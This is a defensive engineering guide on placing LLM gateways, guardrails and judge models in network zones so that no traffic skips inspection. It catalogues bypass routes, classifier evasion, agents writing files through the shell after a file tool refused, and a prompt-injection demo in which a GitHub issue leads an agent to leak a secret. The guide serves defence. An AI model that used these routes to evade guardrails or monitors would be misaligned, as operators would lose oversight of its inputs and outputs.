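# Network zones for AI deployments: keeping traffic from bypassing the guardrails

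## What zones, guardrails and judges are, and what counts as a bypass

A network zone is a group of components, such as servers or cloud services, that share one set of rules about which connections may enter and leave. Companies have long used zones to prevent, for example, a public website from connecting to a payroll database. Organisations that run large language models now also use zones to make every request to a model, and every reply from it, pass through a check.

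A guardrail inspects text on its way into or out of a model and can block or alter it. For instance, it can mask personal data or stop prompt injection, where someone plants instructions to override the operator's own. Because a guardrail is separate from the model, operators can change its rules without retraining the model. But the model also runs without the guardrail, so anyone who can reach the model by another route can use it without those checks.

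### One request, there and back

Suppose an employee types a question into a company's chat application. The application is a consumer, meaning any person, application, agent or scheduled job that sends requests to a model. (An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using software tools to act.) To send the question, the application needs an address, which identifies a machine on a network, and a port, a number that identifies one program on that machine. The model endpoint is the network address where a model accepts requests.

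In a sound deployment, the application connects to a gateway instead of directly to the model endpoint. The gateway is a kind of proxy, a program that accepts a connection in place of the real destination and then opens its own connection to it. Each chat request therefore crosses the network as two connections, one from the application to the gateway and one from the gateway to the model. Most zone design depends on this separation. The connection that reaches the model comes from the gateway's address no matter who typed the question, so a rule at the model's end can admit only the gateway.

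Inspection happens between the two connections. *Guardrails at the gateway*, by Google engineers Song and Wang (2026), describes the sequence on Google's service for running clusters of servers. The prompt arrives at a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over many machines. An extension of the gateway intercepts the prompt and sends its text to Model Armor, Google's guardrail service, which scans it against the operator's policy. If the prompt fails the scan, the user gets an error and the model never receives the prompt. If it passes, the gateway forwards it to a server running the model, intercepts the reply, and has Model Armor scan that too before the user gets it. In this arrangement, Model Armor returns its verdict to the gateway, which acts on it, and never contacts the model. A request that bypasses the gateway therefore also bypasses the guardrail.

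Some guardrails only match patterns in the text. Others query a judge, a second model that decides whether a prompt or reply is acceptable. Meta's Llama Guard can serve as a judge. SCC DigitalHub's *AI Service Guardrails*, the documentation for a platform that deploys AI services, describes it as a separate classifier that runs alongside the main model and can check both prompts and replies. According to *Tether* (2026), many production agent systems also use a judge to review commands before they run. A judge has its own endpoint, so it also needs to be placed in a zone.

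The remaining piece is whatever stops the application from skipping the gateway. That is the job of a firewall, which Scarfone and Hoffman (2009), in *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, define as a device or program that controls traffic between networks or machines with differing security postures. A firewall rule typically names a source, a destination and a port, and allows or denies the connection. Operators rarely write rules machine by machine. They place machines in a subnet, a contiguous block of addresses, and write one rule for the block. Say the gateway runs in the subnet 10.0.1.0/24 (the 256 addresses that begin with 10.0.1), and the model accepts requests on port 8000 of 10.0.3.20. The simplest rules for the model's zone are then:

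```
allow  10.0.1.0/24  ->  10.0.3.20  port 8000
deny   everything else
```

The second line is default deny. NIST, the US standards institute, requires contractors that hold sensitive government data to "deny all, permit by exception". STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* shows that this requirement covers traffic in both directions. Traffic entering a zone is ingress, and traffic leaving it is egress. The gateway's call to the model is egress from the gateway's zone and ingress to the model's, so both zones' rules must allow it. If the firewall tracks connections, the model's reply needs no rule of its own because it returns over the connection the gateway opened.

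### Path bypass, content evasion, and a guardrail that is off

A path bypass is a request or reply that avoids the inspection point. SCC DigitalHub describes a team that builds the guardrail into its chat application, which checks everything it sends, but another program then calls the AI service directly. That program might be a reporting script whose author found the model's address in a configuration file. Nobody has tricked the guardrail, and the script's prompts may be harmless, but nothing has checked them. Replies can also bypass the output check if the model server writes them to shared storage and the application reads them from there.

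The same documentation recommends a proxy for enforcement "that cannot be bypassed". That claim is too strong, because a proxy in front of a model doesn't restrict access to the model's own endpoint. If the endpoint accepts connections from anything other than the gateway, callers such as the reporting script can still bypass the proxy.

In content evasion, the guardrail inspects the text and wrongly passes it. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers to score each prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 1, and chose blocking thresholds between 0.37 and 0.80. Some prompts already labelled as toxic scored between 0.002 and 0.070, so a deployment with such a classifier would have inspected them and let them through.

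Zones address path bypass. They cannot improve those low scores, because the harmful prompt arrives over a connection that the rules permit. Simple packet-filter firewalls do not analyse content (NIST, 2009). More advanced firewalls can, but one that judges prompts is acting as a guardrail and can make the same mistakes. Improving the classifier does not prevent path bypass, because the classifier never receives those requests.

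A guardrail can also be on the path but not running. Song and Wang demonstrate this with a prompt asking how to threaten a neighbour. With the gateway's extension disabled, the prompt went straight to the model. The model happened to refuse, but the log showed an ordinary success code (HTTP 200) and no structured record of an attack. With the extension enabled, the same prompt produced an error and a security event. Every firewall rule held in both cases, so a test of the network alone would find no difference. If a gateway fails open, meaning it lets traffic through when inspection cannot finish, the same thing happens for as long as the guardrail is down.

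All of these can look alike to someone reading a bad reply after the fact. With good logs at the model server, the gateway and the guardrail, an operator can usually tell them apart:

| For a request that the model server logged | Gateway entry | Guardrail verdict | Where to repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path bypass | none | none | routes, firewall rules, credentials |
| Guardrail not running | present | none | gateway settings, guardrail service |
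| Content evasion | present | "allow" | the guardrail or its judge |

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

Security engineers worked out the underlying idea for computers that many people shared. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) listed eight design principles, including complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The list grew out of Saltzer's experience with Multics, an early time-sharing system, according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012).

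Several consequences of the principle apply to a model with little change. The principle covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, so a debugging port that an engineer opens during an outage counts as an access. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check is suspect, so a gateway that stores "allow" verdicts for reuse has to discard them when the policy changes.

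Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why default deny is the safer starting point. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block someone, who then complains, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in, and ordinary use may never reveal it. Bypass routes stay hidden for much the same reason, because ordinary traffic all goes through the gateway.

Three years earlier, the US Air Force had wanted to let people with different security clearances share one machine, on the assumption that some of them might be hostile. The report it commissioned, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed the reference monitor, the idea that every reference a program makes to any other program, data or device is checked against a list of authorised references. An implementation must always be invoked, must be tamper-proof, and must be small enough that its analysis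 and tests can be assured to be complete.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not meet the requirements either, because nobody could verify its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

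The wording is almost unchanged in NIST's current catalogue of security controls, as CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows. None of the catalogue's baselines includes the control, not even the one for high-impact systems, so it is a stricter standard than most operators have to meet. It is still useful for assessing guardrails.

"Always invoked" means that every request to the model endpoint and every reply from it is inspected. Anderson added that if the check is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and verifiable. This applies to an evaluation job that has permission to call the model directly. It also applies when the check covers only some paths. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three command-line coding agents and found that each checked file locations in one tool but not in another, so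 a write that the file tool refused could go through the shell. They concluded that an external check is non-bypassable only for the path it covers. Network rules can close the other paths to a model, and credentials can back up those rules. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage cloud systems in which every route an agent could use to make a change accepts only the broker's credentials.

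"Tamper-proof" covers alteration by a program or by hand, according to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*. Consumers and the model must be unable to edit the guardrail's policy, move its threshold or switch it off. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, admit that their company's product only partly meets this requirement. It checks an agent's commands before they run, but it runs on the same machine as the agent, which could edit the configuration that installs it. Signed records would expose later changes to the history but would not prevent anyone from disabling the check. They also rate the product as meeting the "always invoked" requirement, which seems generous because they concede that the agent could invoke a tool by a path the check does not cover. Putting the guardrail in a zone that consumers cannot administer solves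 much of this. It does not fully protect a judge, because, as Li and colleagues observe, a model used as a monitor still has to read text that the monitored party wrote.

Learned classifiers do worst on the last requirement. By "small enough" Anderson meant capable of being proved correct, and a proof needs a statement of what correct behaviour is. For a memory check that is a table of who may touch what. Nobody has an equivalent table for "harmful text". Kezins and colleagues got as far as they could by looking only at the last step of a classifier, where a prompt has become a list of numbers $x$, and the score is a weighted sum $w \cdot x + b$ squeezed into the range 0 to 1 by an increasing function $\sigma$. They drew boxes around the points that 10,000 toxic statements produced. If a box runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$ in each dimension, the lowest sum anywhere inside it is

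$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b$$

and if $\sigma(z_{\min})$ is above the blocking threshold, the classifier catches every point in the box. No classifier passed, with one large box or with several small ones.

That result alone is weaker than it sounds, because the lowest corner of a box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. The researchers also trained the classifiers specifically for the experiment and tested them only on toxicity. The low-scoring prompts described earlier are firmer evidence because they are real sentences. The classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of the three, had caught all 100 harmful prompts in its test set but still missed some among the 10,000. Anderson had made the general point that when a team hired to break into a computer system fails, the system's security is still unknown. More training data does not remove this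 uncertainty. As *BarrierSteer* (2026) argues about a related method, safety data are finite and the space of possible outputs is enormous, so a learned boundary cannot certify every case.

A guardrail simple enough to verify can still be fairly weak. Taneja and Weber use a fixed text matcher, the only part of their system that they say meets this standard. When they rewrote commands in eight ways that left the effect unchanged, the matcher recognised an average of 52% of the rewritten versions.

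Firewall rules are easier to reason about. An engineer can list every connection that the two lines above permit, and try the ones they forbid. Only the policy is this small. The firewall's own software and the control plane, the systems through which administrators change the rules, are larger and have not been proved correct. Still, being able to check the policy this way is a good reason to have the network rules guarantee that traffic cannot skip inspection, and to rely on the classifier only for judging the text.

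## Map every route to the model and state the rule to enforce

Firewall rules can close only the routes that somebody knows about, and an architecture diagram usually omits routes that the designers didn't intend. A more useful map is a directed graph, a set of points (vertices) connected by one-way arrows (edges). Each vertex represents something that can send, relay or receive text, such as a group of users, an application, a gateway, a judge or a model endpoint. An edge from $u$ to $v$ means that $u$ can connect to $v$ and $v$ will accept its request.

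### What makes an edge

An edge needs both a network route and a credential. Let $R(u,v)$ mean that the network will carry a connection from $u$ to $v$, and let $K(u,v)$ mean that $u$ can present a credential that $v$ accepts. Then the set of edges $E$ is

$$(u,v) \in E \iff R(u,v) \text{ and } K(u,v)$$

so removing either one removes the edge. A default-deny firewall in front of the model removes the route. PayPal's gateway removes the credential. Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, describe how more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications reach over 100 models through it. Callers present an internal credential, and the gateway then obtains the provider's credential, uses it and never returns it. A provider credential that the gateway holds and consumers never see is a brokered credential. An application that connects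 straight to the provider has nothing the provider would accept, so there is no edge, even if the application has open internet access.

It is easy to get $K$ wrong. A model server that asks for no credential accepts everyone, so the network route alone makes an edge. A notebook with no key of its own effectively has one if it can read the store where the keys are kept. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* explains that ordinary scanners miss such cases because they typically check one resource's settings at a time, while this problem lies in the relationship between two. Sasidharan and colleagues describe how long-lived keys spread, with no central place to revoke them, when applications integrate directly with providers. Installing a gateway doesn't revoke those old keys, and each copy preserves its edge until somebody revokes it.

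It is sturdier to remove both the route and the credential, because a single mistake can bring either of them back.

### Routes that inventories miss

Asking each team which models it calls will mostly turn up the ordinary traffic. It works better to start at the model and go backwards. For each model endpoint, list every source that the firewall admits and everyone who can obtain a credential it accepts, then do the same for each of those sources. Some routes are particularly likely to be missing from the first draft:

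- Notebooks. A data scientist gets a direct connection to compare two versions of a model, and the connection and its key outlive the experiment.
- Scheduled jobs. They run under service accounts, often at night, and some are older than the gateway.
- Old test endpoints and old gateways. PayPal moved to its current gateway one capability at a time and is still retiring the earlier implementation. During any migration like this, the old service may keep its credentials and its route to the models, so it needs a vertex of its own.
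- Administrative ports. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, listens on port 11434 by default, and the interface there can list the installed models and also run prompts. A port that someone opens for management may therefore answer prompts too. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), an internet-wide measurement study, advises operators to bind such programs to the loopback interface, which only programs on the same machine can reach.
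- Fallback addresses. If a provider's endpoint is unavailable, PayPal's gateway retries once at another. The retry leaves from the gateway, so it causes no bypass as long as inspection has already happened. A second address in the application's own settings is a different matter. It adds an edge from the application to a model, and if the application uses it only when the gateway is down, ordinary logs won't show it.

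The gateway's own list of models is a good start, but it can miss model servers. PayPal's gateway generates both its routing and its published list of models from one registry, so the two always match, but a model server that nobody registered appears in neither. Any map also goes out of date quickly. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) observes that providers, client permissions, fallback conditions and endpoints change more often than deployed code does. Generating the map from current configuration is therefore better than drawing it by hand.

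The graph doesn't need a separate vertex for each of 12,000 developers. Consumers can share a vertex if it gets every edge that any member has. This may produce a false alarm, but it can't hide a route. A gateway, however, should be split into separate vertices for the proxy and each check. In PayPal's design, text requests go through a service that checks identity and policy and, for use cases that require it, looks for sensitive data. Voice calls cross the same proxy on a separate path, which forwards audio as it arrives without buffering it. If one vertex represented the whole gateway, deleting it would remove both paths, and the voice path would look inspected even if nothing examined the audio.

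### The deletion rule

Every path from a consumer to a model must pass through an inspection point. If $C$ is the set of consumers, $T$ the set of models and $S$ the set of inspection points in the graph $G$, then $G - S$ (the graph without $S$ and the edges that touch it) must contain no path from any member of $C$ to any member of $T$.

Graph theorists call a set with this property a vertex cut, or vertex separator: a set of vertices whose removal leaves no path between two others. In a closely related idea from program analysis, a vertex $d$ dominates a vertex $n$ if every path from the starting point to $n$ goes through $d$. To apply this here, we can add an artificial starting point with an edge to every consumer. If there is only one inspection point, the rule then means that it must dominate every model. The rule is about the whole set because, when gateways in two regions can each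 serve a request, neither dominates the model, but the two together can still be a vertex cut.

A load balancer that all traffic crosses also dominates the model, even though it inspects nothing. The graph alone doesn't show which vertices are inspection points, so someone has to identify them.

Deleting the inspection points can reveal a bypass that testing them would miss, because such a test exercises only the normal path. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a control system for agents in which a protected action requires a valid permit. Its test code includes a direct path around the permit check. Unsurprisingly, the action went through on that path, even though every permit mechanism on the normal path still worked correctly.

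A breadth-first search checks the rule. It starts from all the consumers at once and works outwards, ignoring the inspection points:

```
queue   = all consumers
visited = all consumers
while queue is not empty:
    take the first vertex u from queue
    for each edge u -> v:
        if v is an inspection point:   ignore it
        else if v is a model:          record u -> v as a bypass
        else if v is not in visited:   add v to visited and to queue
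the rule holds if the record is empty
```

Each vertex enters the queue at most once, and the search checks each edge at most once, so the running time is $O(V+E)$, which grows in proportion to the number of vertices plus the number of edges. Listing every route would be far slower. If requests pass through 20 stages with two interchangeable components at each, 40 components give $2^{20}$ routes, more than a million. The search instead records the edges by which uninspected traffic first enters a model, and cutting all of those edges is always enough to keep that traffic out.

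### A worked example

Suppose a company has users (U), a batch job (B), a web application (W), a notebook (N), an inspection point (I), a judge (J) and a model (M). Its map has nine edges:

```
U -> W    W -> I    I -> M
U -> N    W -> J    I -> J
B -> M    N -> M    J -> M
```

The designers intended U→W→I→M, with I consulting J. The consumers are U, B, W and N. The web application and the notebook belong in that list because each can send requests that no user typed. If M is the only vertex that counts as a model, the search goes like this:

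| Vertex taken from the queue | New vertices | Bypass edge recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U | none (W and N are already in the queue) | none |
| B | none | B→M |
| W | J (the search ignores I) | none |
| N | none | N→M |
| J | none | J→M |

The surviving routes, from start to end, are U→W→J→M, U→N→M and B→M. No two of them share an edge, so the company has to cut at least three edges to block them all.

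One valid choice is to cut W→J, N→M and B→M. Cutting J→M instead of W→J would also keep consumers away from M, but the web application could still send prompts to the judge. The judge is also a model, and if the search had counted it as one, it would have recorded W→J as a route in its own right. Cutting U→N instead of N→M would not be enough, because the notebook could still call the model on its own.

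The batch job and the notebook still need a model, so the company also adds B→I and N→I. The new map is:

```
U -> W    W -> I    I -> M
U -> N    N -> I    I -> J
          B -> I    J -> M
```

Rerunning the check with I deleted leaves only U→W, U→N and J→M. The search visits U, B, W and N and stops without reaching J or M, so the rule holds. J→M doesn't break the rule because only I can now reach J, although a judge rarely has a reason to call the model it protects.

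A second run with I back in place is worthwhile because a model that nobody can reach also satisfies the deletion rule, and someone who has just broken the service could mistake that for success. In this run, all four consumers should reach M.

### The matching rule for replies

Replies need a separate check, which uses the same search but starts from the models and looks for consumers. With every output inspection point removed from the map, no path may remain that carries text from any model to any consumer.

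In the map for replies, an edge from $u$ to $v$ should mean that text can move from $u$ to $v$, no matter which of them opened the connection. Reversing the arrows of the request map isn't enough, as in the earlier case where a model server, M, leaves its replies in shared storage, D, for the web application, W, to read. Both programs open connections to the storage, so the connection map has M→D and W→D, and no path joins M and W whichever way the arrows point. A map of text movement has the path M→D→W, which remains after the deletion, so the check finds it. The request map needs the same correction wherever a model server collects its prompts from a queue.

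Input and output checks should also be separate vertices, even if one product performs both. By default, PayPal's data protection service checks requests but skips response bodies, and the gateway applies data protection to responses only when a use case's policy requires it. This design is reasonable for keeping card numbers away from outside providers, but if a company wanted to stop harmful replies, the default would meet the requirement for input checks and fail the one for output checks.

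### How network verification checks the same thing

Network engineers call a similar property waypointing, which means that traffic between given points must cross a given device. *Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, 2013) presents NetPlumber, a tool that can check it. NetPlumber's graph has a vertex for each forwarding rule instead of each machine, and an edge wherever a packet that leaves one rule can match the next. The tool injects a flow that represents every possible packet, narrows it at each rule, and examines the path of whatever arrives. When someone changes a rule, it recalculates only the affected part. On three real networks, including Google's, checking a typical rule change against one policy took 50 to 500 microseconds on average. That is fast enough to check every change, and the tool can block one that would break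 the policy.

*Verifying Isolation Properties in the Presence of Middleboxes* (2014) notes that checking whether traffic can bypass a device means looking at the entire network, not just the part near it, because a way around can run through any part of the network. An incomplete route map can therefore miss a way around.

For cloud networks, the main work is *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019), which describes a tool called Tiros. Tiros takes a logical description of how Amazon's network components behave, a snapshot of one customer's configuration and a question such as "can the internet reach any server by remote login?" It combines them into a formula and passes it to an automated solver, without sending any packets. In one of its encodings, the network is a graph with an artificial start and end, and the solver looks for a path between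 them.

On 10,000 randomly selected customer snapshots, the faster of two solvers took a median of 1.39 seconds. It could usually handle artificial networks of 100,000 servers, but it took almost an hour on one with 10,000. This is much slower than a breadth-first search, partly because the solver in Tiros has to work out which packet addresses and ports each edge allows, whereas the route map fixes these before the search begins. The slow test also required finding every open path, and that network had a vast number of them.

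Tiros answers questions about $R$. For $K$, Amazon has a separate tool, Zelkova, which can determine whether an access policy is too permissive, according to *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2019). An operator has to combine the answers from both tools to know whether an edge exists.

Waypointing in such tools relies on a packet passing through the device and continuing, but an AI gateway ends the consumer's connection and opens its own. No packet from the web application should ever reach the model, so the operator should check that W cannot reach M. That check would miss W→J→M if the judge also opens its own connection. To catch such paths, the operator can use the network tool to find which pairs are connected, then run the deletion check on the whole graph.

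If the inspection device forwards packets, as a network firewall does, some tools can apply the deletion rule directly. AWS's *Amazon VPC Reachability Analyzer now supports resource exclusion* (2025) describes how to exclude the firewall from an analysis, so that a "reachable" result means another path exists. The tool can exclude only one component, according to AWS's *Getting started with Reachability Analyzer*. If there are two firewalls, excluding one leaves the legitimate path through the other, which then looks like a bypass. Network Access Analyzer, a related AWS tool, can exclude all network firewalls by type, using a query given in AWS's *Example Network Access Scopes in Network Access Analyzer*. The open-source analyser Batfish has a setting for locations that a path may not cross, as Batfish's *Datamodel classes* shows, and adding the inspection device to that setting has the same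 effect.

A clean result from these tools does not rule out every route to the model. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* states that the analysis includes only IPv4, the older type of internet address, even for a machine that also has an IPv6 address. A model server could therefore pass and still be open over IPv6. The IPv6 measurement study confirmed only one exposed Ollama server, but it warns against concluding that exposure is negligible elsewhere. Network Access Analyzer, a related tool, does not report paths that involve other accounts or regions, according to AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026). If the models run in one team's account and the notebooks in another's, it will miss the paths between them.

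Both the tools and the route map also describe a single configuration, but a network passes through intermediate ones during a change, and each of those needs its own check. Beckett, Gupta and colleagues (2017) say in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* that their method covers only the stable states a network settles into. *Good Network Updates for Bad Packets* argues that waypointing must hold under the old policy, the new policy and every combination that arises during the update. For example, if a gateway is being replaced and the model's firewall admits the new one before anyone has attached its guardrail, traffic can bypass the guardrail until it is attached, even though the maps from before and after the change both pass.

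### What the map leaves open

The map shows which connections are possible, but not which ones carried traffic, whether inspection ran, or whether the verdict was right. It would look the same with the guardrail switched off, as in Song and Wang's demonstration, so finding that kind of failure takes tests and logs on the running system.

*What's (Not) Validating Network Paths* (2018) surveys schemes for proving which path a packet took. Each router uses a shared secret to mark the packet, so that the destination can verify the route. These schemes could prove that a prompt had passed through the guardrail's machine, but not that the guardrail had checked it.

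The map can also include routes that no text follows, because a component with an edge in and an edge out does not necessarily relay anything. A judge, for example, might have network access to the model but no code that calls it. The unused edge is still worth cutting, since the component's code can change without anyone updating the map, and removing the edge has almost no downside.

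## Choose the zones and decide where each component sits

A zone layout determines which of the existing connections in a route map the network will allow. Operators can apply the deletion rule to a layout before anyone builds it. The layout here has seven zones and suits an organisation that runs its own model. With a hosted model, the provider's endpoint replaces the model zone.

### A reference layout

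- The consumer zone holds applications, notebooks, agents, scheduled jobs and employees' computers.
- The gateway zone holds the proxy, which identifies each caller and keeps the brokered credentials.
- The guardrail zone holds the service that checks text.
- The judge zone holds the second model, which the guardrail consults.
- The model zone holds the servers that answer prompts.
- The data-and-tool zone holds document stores, databases and the programs that agents use.
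- The management zone holds the control plane, the administrators' workstations and the log store.

The firewall allows these connections and denies everything else:

| From | To | Port and protocol | Identity required | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consumer | Gateway | 443, HTTPS | Internal credential of a user or application | Send prompts and tool requests |
| Gateway | Guardrail | 8443, HTTPS | Gateway's certificate | Have text checked |
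| Guardrail | Judge | 8001, HTTPS | Guardrail's certificate | Get a second model's verdict |
| Gateway | Model | 8000, HTTPS | Gateway's certificate or a brokered credential | Forward prompts that passed |
| Gateway | Data and tools | 443, HTTPS | Gateway's certificate and the caller's identity | Fetch documents and run tools, so that the results can be inspected |
| Administrators' workstations | All other zones | 22, SSH (remote login); 9443, HTTPS | Named administrator with a second login factor | Maintain and configure |
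| All zones | Log store | 6514, encrypted syslog | Sender's certificate | Deliver logs |

A certificate is a file with which a program proves its identity. Ports 8000, 8001, 8443 and 9443 are only examples.

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, labels the text it sends to a separate guardrail as a request or a response. If a request header is not on an allowed list, LiteLLM sends the guardrail only a note that the header was present, so a consumer's credential can stay at the gateway.

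You can test the layout by deleting the gateway and the guardrail from the map and searching for a path from the consumers to the model. Consumers can still send logs to the management zone, which can log in to the model servers, so the search will find a path if the map shows management as one vertex. The log store and the workstations therefore need separate vertices, and the log store must not open any connections. Consumers must not be able to read the log store, because it may contain replies that the output check blocked.

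An administrator who logs in to a model server can still bypass the guardrails by sending the model a prompt directly. Somebody has to maintain the server, so the operator can limit this route but not close it. ANSSI's *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (2024), a guide from France's national cybersecurity agency, recommends dedicated accounts, dedicated workstations and temporary credentials for this work. It also warns against using an AI system to deploy firewall rules automatically, which is a good reason to keep agents out of the management zone.

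The firewall cannot make the gateway call the guardrail. If someone removes that step from the gateway's settings, prompts go straight to the model without breaking any rule in the table. To enforce the step through the network, an operator can put the guardrail in line, so that the gateway connects only to the guardrail and only the guardrail connects to the model. The guardrail then has to relay whole conversations and hold the model's credential, which makes it larger and harder to verify. The arrangement in the table is probably easier to run, but it needs an alert for requests that reach the model without a guardrail verdict.

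The model zone opens no connections except to the log store. To use a tool, the model puts the request in its reply to the agent, and the agent sends the request through the gateway. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes a comparable restriction in a four-zone layout for agents. It treats the planner zone, which may contain the language model, as untrusted. A context zone supplies identities and approved sources, a governance zone applies fixed rules, and the tools in an execution zone act only on an explicit decision from the governance zone. The planner zone can also contain the component that retrieves documents, whereas the seven-zone layout keeps documents apart from the model because retrieved text needs checking too.

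The zones in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They would not by themselves send a prompt through a guardrail.

### Which zones a small deployment can merge

Seven zones can run on fewer than seven machines. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system in Bonn with three network zones on a single server.

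Merging two zones puts their members under one set of rules, so each member gains every permission the other zone had. Members of the merged zone can often also connect to each other without crossing a firewall. Before merging, it is worth adding the new connections to the route map and rerunning the deletion check.

| Merger | What it costs | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrail and judge | A flaw in the judge's server software can expose the guardrail's policy | Usually the first merger to make |
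| Gateway and guardrail | The guardrail, which reads untrusted text all day, gains a route to the model and sits beside the brokered credentials | Reasonable in a small deployment |
| Judge and model | The guardrail gains a route to the model, and someone who takes over the model server may be able to alter the judge | Acceptable if hardware is scarce |
| Model and data-and-tool | Tools can call the model without going through the gateway | Avoid, especially if a tool runs code or fetches outside content |
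| Consumer and gateway | Every application gains the gateway's route to the model | Never |
| Management and any other | Someone who takes over a member of the zone can try to change the policy | Never |

Merging the consumer and gateway zones fails the deletion check. If the chat application moves into the gateway's subnet, the model's firewall also lets its traffic through, and only a credential check can stop it from calling the model directly.

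Merging the judge with the model can save money because both need expensive graphics processors, but ANSSI accepts shared processors only for models with the same sensitivity and security requirements. A judge that reads the same prompts and replies as the model probably matches its sensitivity. The judge's security requirements are arguably stricter, though, because it helps decide what consumers receive. A separate cluster for classifiers avoids the problem but costs more.

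A small company could reasonably use four zones: consumers, inspection (the gateway, guardrail and judge together), models and management. Its databases can stay where they are, as long as they accept AI-related connections only from the inspection zone.

### Four places for the guardrail

The reference layout puts the guardrail behind a shared gateway. The guardrail could instead be a library inside each application, a sidecar (a small proxy that runs beside one application and handles its outgoing calls) or a service that the model provider runs.

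| Place | Who can skip it | What it can inspect | Delay | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Library | The application's own code, and any program without the library | The whole conversation, tool calls before they run, and the application's internal data | The check | Application team |
| Sidecar | Any program without one, and often whoever configures the application's network | The application's outgoing calls, if they are readable at that point | The check and a hop within one machine | Application or platform team |
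| Shared gateway | Anyone with another route to the model | Requests and replies from every consumer that uses it | The check and extra network hops | Central platform or security team |
| Provider's service | Users of any model or access method that it does not cover | Text that the provider makes available to it | The check, often without an extra hop | Provider, under the customer's policy |

For preventing bypass, the most important difference is whether the model endpoint can distinguish inspected requests from uninspected ones. It can't with a library, because the same program sends both from the same address with the same credential. Sidecars have a similar weakness on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, because an application and its sidecar normally share an address, though a credential that only the sidecar holds would help. A shared gateway is the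 best place for a check that nobody may skip, because it has its own address and credential, and the operator can use both to block requests that bypass it.

Guardrails in different places can work together. In one pattern from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), each agent's sidecar removes personal data and limits what the agent can do, then forwards its calls to a central gateway. The gateway applies rules that span several agents, such as budgets. Local checks stay fast, and the model still has to accept connections only from the gateway.

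A library's main advantage is context. Matsuzaki's *Securing AI agents*, written for the monitoring company Datadog, compared Datadog's in-application guardrail with the controls on an agent that Amazon manages. A user asked each agent to summarise a GitHub issue that contained a hidden instruction to fetch a secret and include it in the answer. The Datadog guardrail ran before the first model call, before and after each tool call, and before the final answer. It allowed the user's question and the request to read the issue, then flagged the issue's text, the request for the secret, the secret itself and the final answer.

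On the managed agent, the developer could run a guardrail only inside the function that carried out each tool call, which received the current call but not the conversation. The guardrail could therefore recognise the secret in a tool's output but couldn't assess the model's decision to request it. Matsuzaki turned blocking off in both tests to watch the attack run, and says that either product could have stopped it. This was one attack in a vendor's own demonstration, so it is better evidence of what a guardrail can inspect from each position than of which product catches more attacks.

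The comparison leaves out a shared gateway, which could have inspected much of the same material. Matsuzaki's sample code sends the model the full list of messages on every turn, so a gateway in front of the model would receive the user's question, the tool request in the model's reply, the tool's result in the next prompt, and the final answer. It would miss anything that doesn't pass through it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives memory reads and actions inside an agent's code sandbox as examples. For an agent with powerful tools, a library is a useful second check.

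The Datadog checks took between about 1.5 and 2.2 seconds each, and the six in this short exchange added more than ten seconds. A gateway can add much less delay. Sasidharan and colleagues measured a median delay of 4 milliseconds on the core request path of PayPal's gateway, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, with a simulated model behind it. The gateway handled more than 2,200 requests per second on two servers with four virtual processors each. The two measurements cover different work, but they suggest that an operator who wants a faster service should look first at the checks, then at the extra hop through the gateway.

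Streamed replies are harder to handle because the model often sends them in small chunks as it writes, and one reply can contain thousands. PayPal's engineers didn't want each chunk to wait for a round trip to another process, so they run the code that translates and meters replies inside the proxy. A guardrail in a separate zone requires a round trip. To block harmful output, the gateway has to hold back all or part of the reply until the guardrail finishes checking it.

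The same choice applies to managed services, and the result can depend on which address the consumer uses. Cloudflare, which offers a hosted AI gateway, documents two behaviours for streamed replies. At its gateway addresses, the service holds the full reply, checks it and returns it in one piece. On its general programming interface, the service checks the reply and logs the result, but the consumer receives the full stream whatever the result. An operator who relies on output blocking should therefore permit only the gateway addresses. The output check also skips embedding models, which turn text into numbers, and any model type that the service doesn't recognise.

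Besides adding delay, a central gateway makes operations more complex and can become a single point of failure, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), a paper on a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The consultancy Deloitte considers a mandatory central gateway usually unrealistic for agents inside business platforms such as SAP Joule. It recommends requiring a gateway for a company's central AI platforms, sending tool calls through existing gateways for other software, and collecting activity records from the rest. Activity records don't block anything, so agents covered only by these records belong on the route map as known exceptions, with access to as little sensitive data as possible.

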